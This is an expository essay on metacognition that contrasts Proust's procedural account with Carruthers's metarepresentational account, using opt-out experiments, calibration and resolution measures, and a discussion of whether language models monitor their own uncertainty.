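# Procedural metacognition without metarepresentation, and whether neural networks have it

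## What metacognition is and what the dispute is about

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive activity. Monitoring a cognitive process means assessing how it is going, and controlling it means changing the process, or an action that depends on it, in response. A student does both when she notices that she hasn't understood a page and rereads it. Psychologists have studied this capacity since the 1960s, at first in people who could describe it in words. Later they looked for it in monkeys and other animals, and in children too young to talk about their own minds, and computer scientists now look for it in language models. All of these may adjust what they do to how uncertain they are. It is much less clear that monkeys, infants or language models represent the uncertainty as a state of their own, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether metacognition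 requires that.

### Where the idea came from

The experimental work began with the feeling of knowing a name that one cannot recall. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether that feeling is accurate. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe his procedure in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*. People first tried to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each answer they could not recall, they predicted whether they would recognise it. Then they took a multiple-choice test (Pluto, Venus, Earth or Jupiter). Hart tested two groups, of 22 and 16 people, and in both the feeling was a fairly good guide to what was still in memory.

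In later experiments too, the feeling of knowing predicted recognition fairly well, reliably better than chance but far from perfectly. In one experiment, Nelson and colleagues had 32 undergraduates answer questions until each had missed 21. The students then compared the missed questions three at a time, picking the one whose answer they thought they were most likely to recognise. The correlation between the resulting ranking and success on a four-choice test averaged 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Some of the shortfall comes from the test, because a person can choose the right answer by luck or by ruling out the other three, and the feeling of knowing predicts neither.

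The field got its name from the developmental psychologist John Flavell, who coined "metamemory" in 1971 and later widened it to "metacognition". Georghiades (2004) dates "metacognition" to the early 1970s, though many writers trace it to Flavell's 1979 article, which defined it as knowledge and cognition about cognitive phenomena. The philosopher Joëlle Proust thinks the choice of word did some harm. Her 2019 paper, *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, suggests that Flavell modelled it on "metalanguage", the logicians' term for a language used to describe another language. To Flavell, a feeling of knowing was clearly a judgment about what one knows. On that view, a child who cannot yet think about knowledge cannot have metacognition, so developmental psychologists influenced by Flavell dated its beginnings to the late preschool years.

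Most researchers still start from the model in Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990). It splits cognition into an object-level, which does the learning or remembering, and a meta-level, which supervises it. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level up to the meta-level. Control is the flow down, which starts, continues or stops an activity at the object-level. Nelson and Narens compared the arrangement to a telephone handset, where you listen at one end and speak into the other, and speaking does not tell you what the other party thinks. The relation must also be asymmetric. Two department chairs who discuss their departments pass information both ways, so neither is at a meta-level to the other. Monitoring can also occur without control, as with a time traveller who can observe history but is not allowed to change it.

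A student preparing for an exam goes through the whole loop. She sets a target level of mastery, studies an item, judges how well she knows it, and continues until her judgment reaches the target. The loop can run as intended even when the judgment is wrong. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall every one, and they later recalled 49 percent.

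In Nelson and Narens's account, the meta-level contains a "dynamic model" of the object-level, because a system that steers a process towards a goal needs some model of the process. They give a mental simulation as an example, but their principle leaves open how rich the model must be. Much of the later dispute is about this question. The model could be a body of beliefs about one's own memory, or a single quantity that rises and falls with how easily answers come.

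### Above or about

Nagel (2014), in *The Meanings of Metacognition*, traces the dispute to two meanings of the prefix "meta". It can mean *above*, when one process regulates another, or *about*, when one state represents another. A steam engine's governor is above the engine because it reduces the steam when the shaft spins too fast. An engineer's report is about the engine but need not change how it runs.

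Proust passes on a colleague's remark that in ancient Greek *meta* meant "after", "over", "above" or "between", and never "about". Etymology doesn't settle how to use the word "metacognition", though, and Nagel grants that how widely to use a technical term is to some extent arbitrary. But the choice of definition doesn't determine whether a creature can use its uncertainty to guide its thinking without representing that uncertainty as its own, or whether this is the same capacity that adults use when they say they are unsure.

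The argument depends on three terms. Suppose someone judges that the left of two lines is longer. Her judgment is a *first-order state*, a state about the world or the task. Her thought that she is unsure whether the left line is longer is a *metarepresentation*, a representation of a representation, because it is about her judgment and only indirectly about the lines. On Proust's quite demanding account, metarepresenting requires concepts, including a concept of oneself, and refers to the content of the first-order state. A *nonconceptual representation* is one that its owner can have without concepts for what it represents. For example, a shopper who sees the exact green of a wall can pick out the matching paint without a name or general idea for that particular green.

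*Fluency* is the ease or speed with which something is processed. Black print on white paper is easier to read than yellow letters on an orange screen. People treat this ease as a sign of other things, and Nagel collects several examples. People rate obscure trivia as more likely to be true when they have seen it before, or when it appears in a sharper colour contrast. In an experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, people recalled either six occasions on which they had behaved assertively, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard. Those who recalled twelve had twice as much evidence of their own assertiveness but rated themselves less assertive, apparently because the examples had been so hard to find. Psychologists call ease or difficulty a *metacognitive feeling* when a person is aware of it and it bears on whether to go on, stop or check.

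Proust holds that such feelings can guide thinking without metarepresentation. She calls this procedural metacognition and distinguishes it from conceptual metacognition, which works through judgments about what one knows. The philosopher Peter Carruthers explains the evidence from animals and infants with first-order states alone.

Each reading of the prefix has a weakness. If "above" is all that metacognition takes, the definition is far too broad. As darkness falls, the human nervous system relies less on sight and more on touch and hearing, with almost perfect balance. Nagel points out that nobody counts this as metacognition, because the blurred visual signal loses influence automatically and no separate process evaluates it. So those who favour "above" need a further condition. Proust requires that one subsystem evaluate or represent another. Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill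 Learning*, reserves metacognitive control for regulation that aims at a mental state for its own sake, and counts regulating one's attention for some outward purpose as only cognitive control. By that standard, an animal that skips a hard question to get more food probably would not qualify. The "about" reading can settle the question by definition, before anyone has run an experiment. Proust complains that defining metacognition as second-order turns a theory into a matter of words.

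### The opt-out task

Unlike Hart's procedure, the opt-out task doesn't need subjects who can say what they expect. The subject learns a task with right and wrong answers, such as making one response to dense patterns of dots and another to sparse ones, and can decline trials. If it mostly declines trials it would have got wrong, its behaviour is sensitive to uncertainty.

Frances Balcomb and LouAnn Gerken gave such a task to children of about three and a half. Proust reports that the children learned a set of pairs and then took a memory test in which they could skip items. A further test allowed no skipping, so it also measured their memory for the items they had skipped. The children did better on the items they had accepted.

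The pay-offs decide when declining is worthwhile. Let a correct answer earn +1, a wrong one −1 and a declined trial 0, and let *p* be the chance of being right. Answering then earns on average

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1,

which is above zero only when *p* is above one half. Below that, declining pays. Say a child faces ten trials with four pictures to choose from on each. She remembers six of the items well, with a 0.9 chance of being right, and has forgotten four, which leaves her a blind guess at 0.25. Answering everything earns her 6 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.5 = 2.8 on average. Answering six and declining four earns 4.8.

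The threshold changes with the rewards and penalties. If a correct answer earns *r*, a wrong one loses *c* and declining earns *s*, answering is the better choice when *p* exceeds (*s* + *c*)/(*r* + *c*). In the example above, a reward of 0.2 for declining raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. This matters for tasks with only two choices, such as the dots, where a blind guess is right half the time. Under the +1, −1, 0 scheme, a guess there earns the same on average as declining, so an experimenter has to reward declining, or punish errors more heavily, to give the subject a reason to opt out.

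This arithmetic is the same whether or not the subject thinks about its own mind. One child may think "I don't remember this one" and skip the question. Another may feel a hesitation and skip it without any thought about memory. A monkey may have learned that dot patterns of middling density tend to go badly, which is a fact about the patterns. A coin-sorting machine that returns any coin whose weight falls near the border between two kinds follows the same sort of policy, and nobody supposes that it reflects on its limitations. Good opting out shows that something inside the subject or in the stimulus varies with the chance of success and drives the choice, but it doesn't show what that something represents.

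### Uncertainty inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token *i* is then exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*. The software around the network picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the text is "The capital of Australia is", the network might put 0.70 on "Canberra", 0.25 on "Sydney" and 0.05 on everything else. Over many draws, about a quarter of the answers would be Sydney.

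These *token probabilities* reflect a kind of uncertainty, but only about how the text continues. A popular mistake can get a high probability because people often write it. A model can also split its probability between "Canberra", "the city of Canberra" and other wordings of the same answer, so that each wording gets a low probability even though the fact is not in doubt. If the model writes "I am 90 percent sure", the network produces that sentence in the same way as the answer. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) warn in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that stated confidence and confidence computed from token probabilities do not measure the same thing.

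Researchers can also look at the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes the text, before the network produces its scores. An *activation direction* is a direction in the space of such lists along which some property varies, much as altitude may vary along one direction on a map. To look for a direction connected with being right, a researcher might run a model on a thousand questions, average the activations separately for correct and incorrect answers, and subtract one average from the other.

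*Probing* means reading a property out of the activations. In the simplest case, the researcher multiplies the activations *h* for a new question by the direction *v*, entry by entry, and adds up the products. For example, if *h* = (1, 2) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. *Steering* means changing the activations along the direction and watching what the model then writes. Adding three times *v* to *h* gives (2.8, 4.4), which raises the reading to 5.2.

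Probing and steering support different conclusions. A successful probe shows that a network contains certain information, but not whether any later step uses it, which is what steering tests. van Duijn and colleagues report that models have directions for emotion concepts, and that steering along them changes the output. In Nelson and Narens's terms, a probe that picks out wrong answers has found something that a meta-level could monitor, but showing that a meta-level does monitor it takes further evidence.

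### Calibration and resolution

Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways, whatever its source. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and the rate of success, so about 70 percent of the answers given at 70 percent confidence should be right. *Resolution* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, trial by trial. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each answer ten questions and get six right.

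| | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | Calibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 60% | perfect | none |
| Ben | 90% | 70% | poor | perfect |
| Clara | 100% | 0% | perfect | perfect |

Anna gives every answer 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help you tell which answers to trust. Ben's average confidence is 82 percent, which is much too high, but every answer he gives at 90 percent is right and every answer he gives at 70 percent is wrong.

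The difference affects their scores if all three may decline questions and go by their stated confidence. Anna's and Ben's confidence never falls below 50 percent, so they answer everything and score 6 − 4 = 2. Clara declines four questions and scores 6. Ben can match her score by learning to decline whenever he feels only 70 percent sure, but no such rule helps Anna.

Gamma, the correlation that Nelson and colleagues computed, is a measure of resolution. Every right answer is paired with every wrong one, and gamma is the number of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence, minus the number in which it had the lower, divided by the sum of the two. The right answer had the higher confidence in all 24 of Ben's pairs, so his gamma is 1. Had he been 95 percent sure of one of his errors, the wrong answer would have had the higher confidence in six pairs, and gamma would have dropped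 to (18 − 6)/24 = 0.5. The undergraduates' gamma of 0.29 means that the right answer had the higher confidence in about 65 pairs in a hundred.

Resolution also tends to rise with skill at the task. Psychologists therefore often compare two numbers from signal detection theory, d′, which measures how well a subject tells the stimuli apart, and meta-d′, which measures on the same scale how well the subject's confidence tells right answers from wrong ones. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is the usual measure of monitoring efficiency. The names of these measures vary. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of work on language models by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), uses "metacognitive sensitivity" to mean resolution, whereas Proust defines it as the calibration of the monitoring.

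### Loose uses of the word

Liu and colleagues also find that machine-learning papers do not agree on a definition of metacognition. The word often refers to a model reviewing and revising its own output, which they judge to fit the psychologists' concept only loosely. The definitions they list include the ability to evaluate one's competence from internal representations and the assessment of whether a model knows something. One paper they cite defines "metacognitive confidence" as a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true.

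Some papers interpret "above" broadly. In *AI Training Manager* (2026), the object-level is a network's training run, and the meta-level is a controller that monitors the run and corrects it within limits. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026) spreads the regulation over models, tools, users and organisations. Others start from "about". *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) defines metacognition as reasoning about any aspect of cognition, even when it involves mistaken theories, so a person who ponders her supposed powers of extrasensory perception is engaged in it. A report of metacognition in a language model may therefore be based on confidence scores or on passages where the model's text goes back over an earlier step, and a reader has to check the method to find out which.

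## The procedural account: monitoring one's thinking without representing it

Proust has argued since the early 2000s that a creature can monitor and control its thinking without representing it. In *Does metacognition necessarily involve metarepresentation?*, Proust (2003) claimed that metacognition requires only that a system monitor its own internal feedback through quantitative cues, which a system that performs one kind of task can do. Members of species with a theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts to oneself and others, may also redescribe this activity in mental terms. For example, a person who skips a question may say "I'm not sure I remember", while a monkey skips it without comment. On Proust's view, the person's sentence describes monitoring that would have happened even if they had said nothing.

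### Trying to recall a name

Suppose a woman feels that she knows a name but can't recall it. In a 2016 blog post, *How does metacognition work?*, Proust compares three explanations of how she evaluates her own memory. The first is that she looks directly at its content, much as Descartes thought a mind could see the truth of a clear and distinct idea. The second, which is how Carruthers explains self-knowledge, is that she infers what she knows from her sensations, emotions and beliefs about herself, much as she would infer what somebody else knows. The third, Proust's own, is that she has no access to the content and judges by how the search is running.

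The psychologist Asher Koriat found that people can have a strong feeling of knowing even when the fragments that come to mind are wrong, which counts against the idea of direct access. Suppose the woman is trying to recall who composed *The Four Seasons*, and she thinks of a C and the ending "-elli", which fit Corelli and not Vivaldi. If she were inspecting the stored answer, those fragments should weaken her feeling of knowing. On Koriat's account they strengthen it, because the feeling depends on how much comes to mind.

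Koriat calls this experience-based monitoring and contrasts it with monitoring that relies on concepts and beliefs. The entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of the second kind: students whose confidence in their own learning follows the stereotype that men are better at mathematics. A student can apply that stereotype to herself before she has seen any questions, whereas a feeling of knowing comes only from trying to answer them. Proust calls this activity-dependence. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she argues that the rival view can't explain it, since you can attribute a state to someone without performing the task yourself.

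Someone who thinks we infer our own states can answer that argument by saying that the attempt itself supplies the evidence. The woman tries, notices fragments arriving, and concludes that she probably knows the name. Activity-dependence rules out self-evaluation from general beliefs alone, but the last step could still be an inference about oneself.

### From cues to a decision

On the procedural account, the process begins with the task itself, here a search of memory. Apart from its result, the search has several properties that carry information about success: how long it takes before anything comes to mind, how long it takes altogether, how many rival candidates it brings up, and whether the neural activity behind it settles. If five names come to mind with equal force, at most one of them is right, and according to Proust, neural activity that stays incoherent predicts failure.

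The brain then applies rules of thumb to these properties. Psychologists have proposed several. The accessibility heuristic goes by how much comes to mind, the effort heuristic by how hard the search is, and the cue-familiarity heuristic by how familiar the question seems. These rules become reliable through experience. Suppose a fragment turned up within two seconds in 40 past searches, 30 of which eventually succeeded, and nothing turned up that early in another 40, of which 8 succeeded. The success rate is then 75 percent with an early fragment and 20 percent without one. The woman doesn't calculate these rates and couldn't report them, but her brain has come to treat an early fragment as a sign that the search will succeed.

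Monitoring produces a feeling. Proust traces this idea to the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who proposed in 1968 that repeated exposure makes a stimulus both faster to process and more pleasant. Zajonc speculated that a comparator takes processing properties like speed as input and produces a positive or negative feeling once they pass a threshold. The feeling inclines a person to go on or give up, and its strength affects how much effort they put in. It may also have a bodily side. Proust suggests that activity in the smiling muscle predicts success, and that activity in the frowning muscle goes with a negative evaluation.

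Finally, the feeling guides what the woman does. If it is strong, she keeps searching, and if it fades, she gives up or asks someone. There is an old puzzle about how anyone can feel that she knows something she can't produce. Proust's answer is that the feeling predicts failure now and probable success later, which is why it makes sense to continue. Similarly, curiosity can start a task, confusion can interrupt it, and a feeling of being right can end it.

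Koriat calls the passage from unconscious cues to a conscious feeling the *cross-over principle*. Unconscious heuristics generate the feeling, but because the feeling is conscious, the person can use it flexibly or decide not to use it.

Feelings that arise this way should sometimes mislead, and they do. For example, trivia statements seem truer when they are easier to read. Ravit Nussinson and Koriat showed in 2008 that such effects can persist even after people learn about them. They gave people some anagrams with the solutions and some without, and asked how hard each would be for someone who had not seen it before. The solved ones seemed easier. When the experimenters explained the bias, people corrected their ratings, but the bias returned when they had to say quickly which of two anagrams others would find harder.

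So the feeling survives a belief that contradicts it, which is hard to explain if the feeling is a considered judgment about one's own mind. But the result doesn't show that the feeling represents nothing mental. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal after you have measured them, and we still take the visual experience to represent the lines.

### Vehicle and content

Proust calls her explanation a "vehicle theory". The *content* of a mental state is what it represents, such as that Vivaldi wrote *The Four Seasons*. The *vehicle* is what carries that content, which in humans is a pattern of neural activity with a speed, an intensity and a degree of order. Monitoring the vehicle is like hearing a colleague look for a file in the next room. You can't read the papers, but you can tell fairly well from the drawers opening and shutting whether she's about to find it.

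Her case rests partly on the wrong fragments, which help to produce a feeling of knowing even though they would fail any check on content. It also rests on recordings from single neurons in rats, in which the signals that predicted success depended neither on the stimulus nor on recent rewards. A more general reason is that someone who hasn't yet found a name cannot evaluate it but can evaluate the search, which is already under way.

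In her 2013 book *The Philosophy of Metacognition*, Proust holds that feelings do represent something: cognitive "affordances", or opportunities for mental action. Just as a chair offers the opportunity to sit, a memory search that is going well offers the opportunity to recall. Langland-Hassan, in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, a commentary on that book, points out that this view relies heavily on the distinction between vehicle and content. The feelings represent states of the person's own cognitive system, and they avoid being metarepresentations only because they do not represent the content of those states.

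He also objects that Proust's model of the process is computational. The same computation could run in different physical materials, so it is incidental which neural properties implement it. The later stage of the model responds to a value in the computation, and he thinks it is a mistake to say that this stage represents neural properties rather than the content of the states it evaluates.

Proust could drop the neural wording and keep most of her claim. The time a process takes and the number of rival candidates are properties of the process, whether it runs in a brain or on silicon. You can know both without knowing what the candidates are. Her vehicle theory is most convincing for speed and least convincing for the balance of evidence. Suppose the brain compares the evidence that a pattern of dots is dense with the evidence that it is sparse, and the two are nearly equal. That near-equality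 is a feature of the process, but it is also a relation between two things the brain represents about the dots.

### The two-accumulator model

The balance of evidence matters in the book's model of decision and confidence, which Langland-Hassan describes as having two "adaptive accumulator modules." One makes the decision by gathering evidence for each option until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. The other sets that threshold based on how often decisions made at its current level have succeeded.

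In the dots example, each glance adds one point to "dense" or to "sparse", and the subject answers when either reaches 10. One trial might end 10 to 2 after twelve glances and another 10 to 9 after nineteen. The answer is "dense" both times, but the second is much less certain. If the subject needs to be right eight times in ten but has lately been right only six, the second accumulator adds up the shortfall trial by trial and, when the total is large enough, raises the threshold to 12. Decisions then become slower and more accurate. After a long run with nine or more right in ten, the accumulator can lower the threshold again to save time.

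The second accumulator never handles dots. Its material is the record of successes and failures at a given threshold. This lets Proust say that deciding under uncertainty and assessing one's uncertainty draw on different information, and therefore that one subsystem evaluates another. (Langland-Hassan replies that one could equally describe the second accumulator as tracking how hard the questions are.)

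Some psychologists model both decisions and confidence with a single accumulator. In these models, confidence is the strength of the evidence the accumulator has gathered, reduced according to how long the decision took. The models fit people's confidence reports well. If they are right, the confidence felt on a particular trial may come directly from the decision process, without a separate evaluator. Something would still have to move the threshold between blocks of trials, which is what Proust's second accumulator was designed to do.

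### What the subject has to learn

In her 2019 paper, Proust describes three things that a subject must learn for its self-evaluations to be useful. A woman who plays in a weekly quiz, for example, learns over some months that she gets about six in ten history questions right. This estimate of her chances in a whole type of task is a calibration standard, and she has to keep revising it. She also learns a resolution standard, by which she raises the estimate for a question when an answer comes quickly and lowers it when the answer comes slowly and alongside other candidates. Finally, she needs a decision criterion, which sets how confident she has to be before she answers.

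The criterion depends on the stakes, as in the opt-out task. In a quiz with the first pay-offs from that task, the threshold is 0.5. In one where a wrong answer loses 3 points, it is (0 + 3)/(1 + 3) = 0.75. If she has a 0.7 chance of being right, she should answer in the first quiz and keep quiet in the second, although she is equally sure in both. Koriat and his colleagues found that when the pay-offs changed, people accepted or declined different memory items but still ranked the items by confidence in the same order.

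Proust thinks that reward alone teaches none of this except part of the last step. The other standards depend on *internal reinforcement*, which is learning from feedback that the activity itself produces. One proposal she cites works with confidence prediction errors, the difference between one's present confidence and the confidence that past experience would lead one to expect. In its simplest form, with *c* for present confidence, *m* for expected confidence and *a* for the speed of learning,

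error = *c* − *m*, and the new *m* = *m* + *a* × error.

If the woman expects 0.60 and feels 0.80, the error is +0.20. With *a* at 0.1, she will expect 0.62 next time, even though nobody has yet told her whether her answer was right. Proust reports that such errors are accompanied by activity in the ventral striatum and the ventral tegmental area, deep brain regions also involved in learning from reward.

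A learner with no other source of correction, though, could become more and more confident in mistakes that come easily. Proust accepts that feedback from the environment plays a large part in calibration, and she describes internal reinforcement itself as using past accurate and inaccurate outcomes. The difference from ordinary reward learning must therefore lie in what the learner attaches the outcomes to. One subject might learn that dot patterns of middling density seldom lead to reward, while another learns that slow decisions between closely matched answers seldom succeed. Both decline the same patterns, but only the second can apply what it has learned to a new task, such as comparing the pitch of two tones.

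Confidence can also depend on both reward and internal feedback. People put more effort into a task when more is at stake, and they take their own effort as a reason for confidence. Koriat calls this part of confidence "goal-driven" and the part that comes from feedback during the task "data-driven". A single feeling may contain both, so an experiment that shows an effect of one doesn't rule out the other, and in particular, showing that rewards affect confidence doesn't refute Proust.

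### The argument from function

In *Metacognition and Metarepresentation* (2007), Proust argued that the two differ in function. In her account, metacognition has causal contiguity, epistemic transparency and procedural reflexivity, metarepresentation has open-ended recursion and inferential promiscuity, and each lacks the other's features.

*Causal contiguity* means that the monitoring and the activity it monitors are in direct causal contact. The woman's search for the name produces the signal against continuing, and that signal can stop the search. Metarepresentation does not require such contact. A person can think about what Napoleon believed at Waterloo, or about what she herself believed when she was six.

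*Epistemic transparency* is harder to define. On a natural reading, it means that the activity is open to whoever evaluates it, and they don't need to interpret anyone. The woman can notice that the search is going badly without working out what kind of mental state she's in. Metarepresentations, by contrast, can be opaque. For example, a child can report that her teacher believes spacetime is curved without understanding what that means.

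*Procedural reflexivity* means that the evaluation concerns the system itself because of how the loop works, without anything in the loop referring to the system. A car's fuel gauge shows the level in that car's tank because it is connected only to that tank, so it doesn't need a label identifying the car.

*Recursion* allows one thought to sit inside another without limit, as when Paul suspects that Marie thinks that he doubts her. A feeling of uncertainty doesn't seem to embed like this. *Inferential promiscuity* means that a thought can combine with practically any other to yield a conclusion. From "I'm not sure the train leaves at nine" and "Marie relies on me for train times", Paul can conclude that he ought to warn Marie. The feeling alone makes him check the timetable, but he can't combine it with facts about Marie until he has put it into a thought.

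These differences show that metacognition and metarepresentation are distinct capacities, since each can have features that the other lacks, but they don't show that metacognition works without metarepresentation. Sight-reading music is a kind of reading, even though it requires you to play as you go and reading in general doesn't. Similarly, when the thought "I'm unsure of this name" arises in the middle of a search and makes someone stop, it is a metarepresentation in direct causal contact with what it is about. Recursion and promiscuity belong to thoughts made of concepts. A nonconceptual representation of one's own state, if there are such things, would lack both and still be a metarepresentation.

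Proust can exclude that last possibility because she defines metarepresentation as conceptual. This is uncomfortably close to settling the matter by definition, which is what she accuses Flavell's followers of doing. The list works best against the view she was attacking in 2007, that metacognition is simply theory of mind applied to oneself.

### Whether the feelings must be conscious

The short statement of 2003 mentions only quantitative cues and feedback, not consciousness. By 2019, consciousness has an important role in the account. Carruthers had objected that if predicting and correcting were enough, a great many automatic processes would count as metacognitive. Proust answers that automatic processes drive behaviour blindly, whereas metacognitive heuristics produce conscious feelings that an agent can follow or disregard. She also argues that making a decision requires weighing unlike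 things, such as the chance of being right, the reward and the effort, and that conscious feelings provide a common currency for this.

The psychologist Lynn Reder disagrees with Koriat and holds that metacognition can control behaviour without conscious feelings. Some of the evidence comes from blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the brain's visual areas respond correctly to things they say they can't see. Proust replied, in the discussion under her 2016 post, that it is difficult to tell the absence of a conscious feeling from the presence of an unconscious one, and that researchers need bodily and electrical measures as well as verbal reports. She added that she was still trying to work out why such feelings are conscious at all.

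The common-currency argument doesn't settle it either. A mechanism can put unlike quantities on one scale without any experience, as the formula for the quiz player's threshold does. The argument establishes that some shared scale must exist, but the claim that this scale is a conscious feeling needs separate support. For animals, Proust argues from similarity. Rats and monkeys perform like us in these tasks and use corresponding brain areas, so she finds it unparsimonious to suppose that only humans feel anything.

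### How much of this a network could have

Without the demand for consciousness, much of the account could apply to an artificial neural network. Proust's requirement that one subsystem evaluate or represent another doesn't specify what either is made of. Langland-Hassan's point about computation also supports this, because if the two-accumulator model is a computation, nothing in it requires neurons.

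Some of the cues carry over easily to language models. A model's token probabilities may be concentrated on one candidate or spread over several, which corresponds to the number of competing answers in a human search. Latency carries over less well, because a standard language model passes every token through the same layers whether the question is easy or hard. It doesn't hesitate over a single token as a person hesitates over a name. The number of tokens it takes to reach an answer could serve instead.

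Training could supply the learned heuristics, provided it connects success with features of the network's own processing. If a model declines questions because they look like the obscure ones it used to get wrong, it has learned about the questions, and Proust would count this as stimulus learning however well it worked. Proust also requires the subject to keep revising its standards. Developers usually fix a model's weights once training ends, and after that the model can adjust only to the text in its context window.

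Proust sets two further conditions that are more demanding. Metacognition must belong to the agent as a whole, and its function must be to control the quality of information. The first is hard to apply when, say, a separate program reads a network's activations and blocks doubtful answers, because one would have to decide whether the agent is the network or the network together with the program. A designer or a training process could in principle satisfy the second by giving the signal that function.

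If the feelings must be conscious, as the 2019 paper claims, a network with cues, learned thresholds, a shared scale for confidence and reward, and an excellent ability to opt out would still count as monitoring itself only automatically unless it felt something. Proust's similarity argument for rats does not extend to networks, because a network has no orbitofrontal cortex to compare with ours. She also cites work that traces the subjective side of experience to signals from the heart and gut, which a language model lacks.

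## The metarepresentational account: control is not yet thought about thought

For Carruthers, a process is metacognitive only if it represents some part of cognition, whether or not it is conscious. He thinks that what Proust calls procedural metacognition usually doesn't meet this condition. He accepts that monkeys, apes and some birds make flexible decisions, contrary to the old idea that animals merely link stimuli with rewards. He also accepts that people who decline a hard trial do so because they are uncertain, but he denies that people or monkeys have to represent their uncertainty to act on it.

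Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, take their definition from research on humans, where metacognition means thought about thought. The developmental psychologist Josef Perner uses the word in the same way, and in *Metacognition of Ignorance* (2011) he ties it to reflecting on one's mental states, specifically to knowing that one knows. Young children find this surprisingly hard. A child asked what is in a closed box will often guess, but until the age of four or even six she may be unable to say whether she guessed or knew. Perner asked whether such children merely have trouble with the words or are unaware of what they know. He has also objected that a signal of difficulty may concern the task rather than the subject.

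### Regulating without representing

When you listen to a friend in a noisy café, attention strengthens the signal from her voice and weakens the rest. Attention controls your hearing, but it isn't *about* your hearing. Carruthers and Williams point out that nobody regards attention as a form of metacognition, so controlling another mental process can't be enough for metacognition.

Monitoring a mental state isn't enough for metarepresentation either. Suppose someone at the next table in a café says your name, and you look round. You weren't following that conversation, but a salience system was monitoring it, along with other sights, sounds and memories outside your attention, and estimating how relevant their contents were. The content it picked out as relevant, that someone had said your name, is about the café. The system monitored a state of hearing, but only for information about the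 world.

Carruthers calls a state higher-order only if its content is another mental state. It is also natural to call the processes that direct attention higher-order, because they depend on the perceptions they control and not the other way round, but this dependence does not make them higher-order in Carruthers's sense. His *Two Concepts of Metacognition* (2014) proposes dropping the word "metacognition" from the debate about animals and speaking of *executive* and *metarepresentational* processes instead. Executive processes direct attention, resolve conflicts, and retrieve memories and keep them in mind. Metarepresentational processes produce, for example, a person's report of how confident she is.

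In people, control and thought about thought often occur together. The contents of working memory, the short-term store for what a person is currently thinking about, reach many brain systems at once. One of these is theory of mind, which Carruthers calls mindreading, and it may label an item as a memory. Carruthers doubts that a person needs this label to use the memory. People with autism often have severe difficulties with metarepresentation, yet they can retrieve and use memories.

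Someone might reply that animals represent their own uncertainty without concepts like *uncertain* or *know*. Carruthers and Williams describe two ways this could work. The animal might perceive its own processing much as it perceives a colour. Or it might think about its own state without recognising it as a mental state, just as a walker can think "that might be dangerous" about a shadowy shape without recognising that it is a bear. Both would count as metacognition, but in both the animal still represents something in its own mind.

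Carruthers's standard for metacognition is less demanding than Proust's definition of metarepresentation, which requires concepts. By his standard, a feeling of knowing is metacognitive if it represents the memory search in any way at all. So he has to explain monkeys' behaviour without any representation of their own states, conceptual or not, rather than just show that they lack concepts of mental states.

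### Declining because the prospects look bad

In one version of the opt-out task, macaques judge whether a box of pixels is sparse or dense. A correct answer earns food, and a wrong one brings a time-out before the next trial. The monkeys can also choose a third symbol that takes them straight to the next trial, and most choose it more often as the judgment gets harder. The psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues, who ran many of these experiments, take this as a sign that the monkeys are aware of their uncertainty.

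Carruthers explains it as an appraisal of risk. The monkey rehearses pressing the "dense" key, which puts a representation of that action into its working memory. From what it has learned about the task, it predicts that the press will probably fail. Its valuation systems respond with a negative feeling directed at the imagined action, so pressing "dense" seems bad. The same happens with "sparse". Pressing the third symbol leads to the next trial without a wait, which seems better, so the monkey presses that.

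At every step, the monkey's representations are about keys, food and waiting. A hiker at a stream can do much the same. She imagines jumping and landing in the water, dislikes the prospect and walks on to the bridge. Her uncertainty about the stream's width makes the jump look risky, but she doesn't have to think about that uncertainty, only about the stream and the jump.

People in these experiments respond much as macaques do, and they say that they opted out because they felt unsure. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence for the metacognitive reading. Carruthers and Williams consider it weak evidence, because people can't help interpreting behaviour, including their own, in terms of mental states. A person who is asked afterwards why she declined will correctly infer that she was uncertain, whether or not she noticed it at the time. Even if she did notice, her uncertainty may have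 made her decline without her awareness of it playing any part. Carruthers and Williams cite Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's (1977) finding that people are poor at identifying which of their mental states caused an action.

Carruthers treats the memory tests in a similar way. Robert Hampton showed monkeys a picture, made them wait, and then let them decline a test that required them to pick it out. They declined more often after longer waits. Carruthers thinks the monkeys needed a memory of the picture but didn't need to monitor that memory. In his view, the rule at work is to take the test only if *that* was on the screen, where "that" is whatever the memory image shows. If there is no image, or only a very poor one, taking the test looks like a bad choice. This rule is simpler than the one a human might report, which is to take the test if she can remember the picture.

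In another experiment, by Michael Beran and colleagues, chimpanzees went to collect a briefly available reward when they had answered a memory test correctly and stayed away when they had not. Carruthers and Williams reply that to do this, a chimpanzee only has to judge that the picture it just touched is the one it saw earlier.

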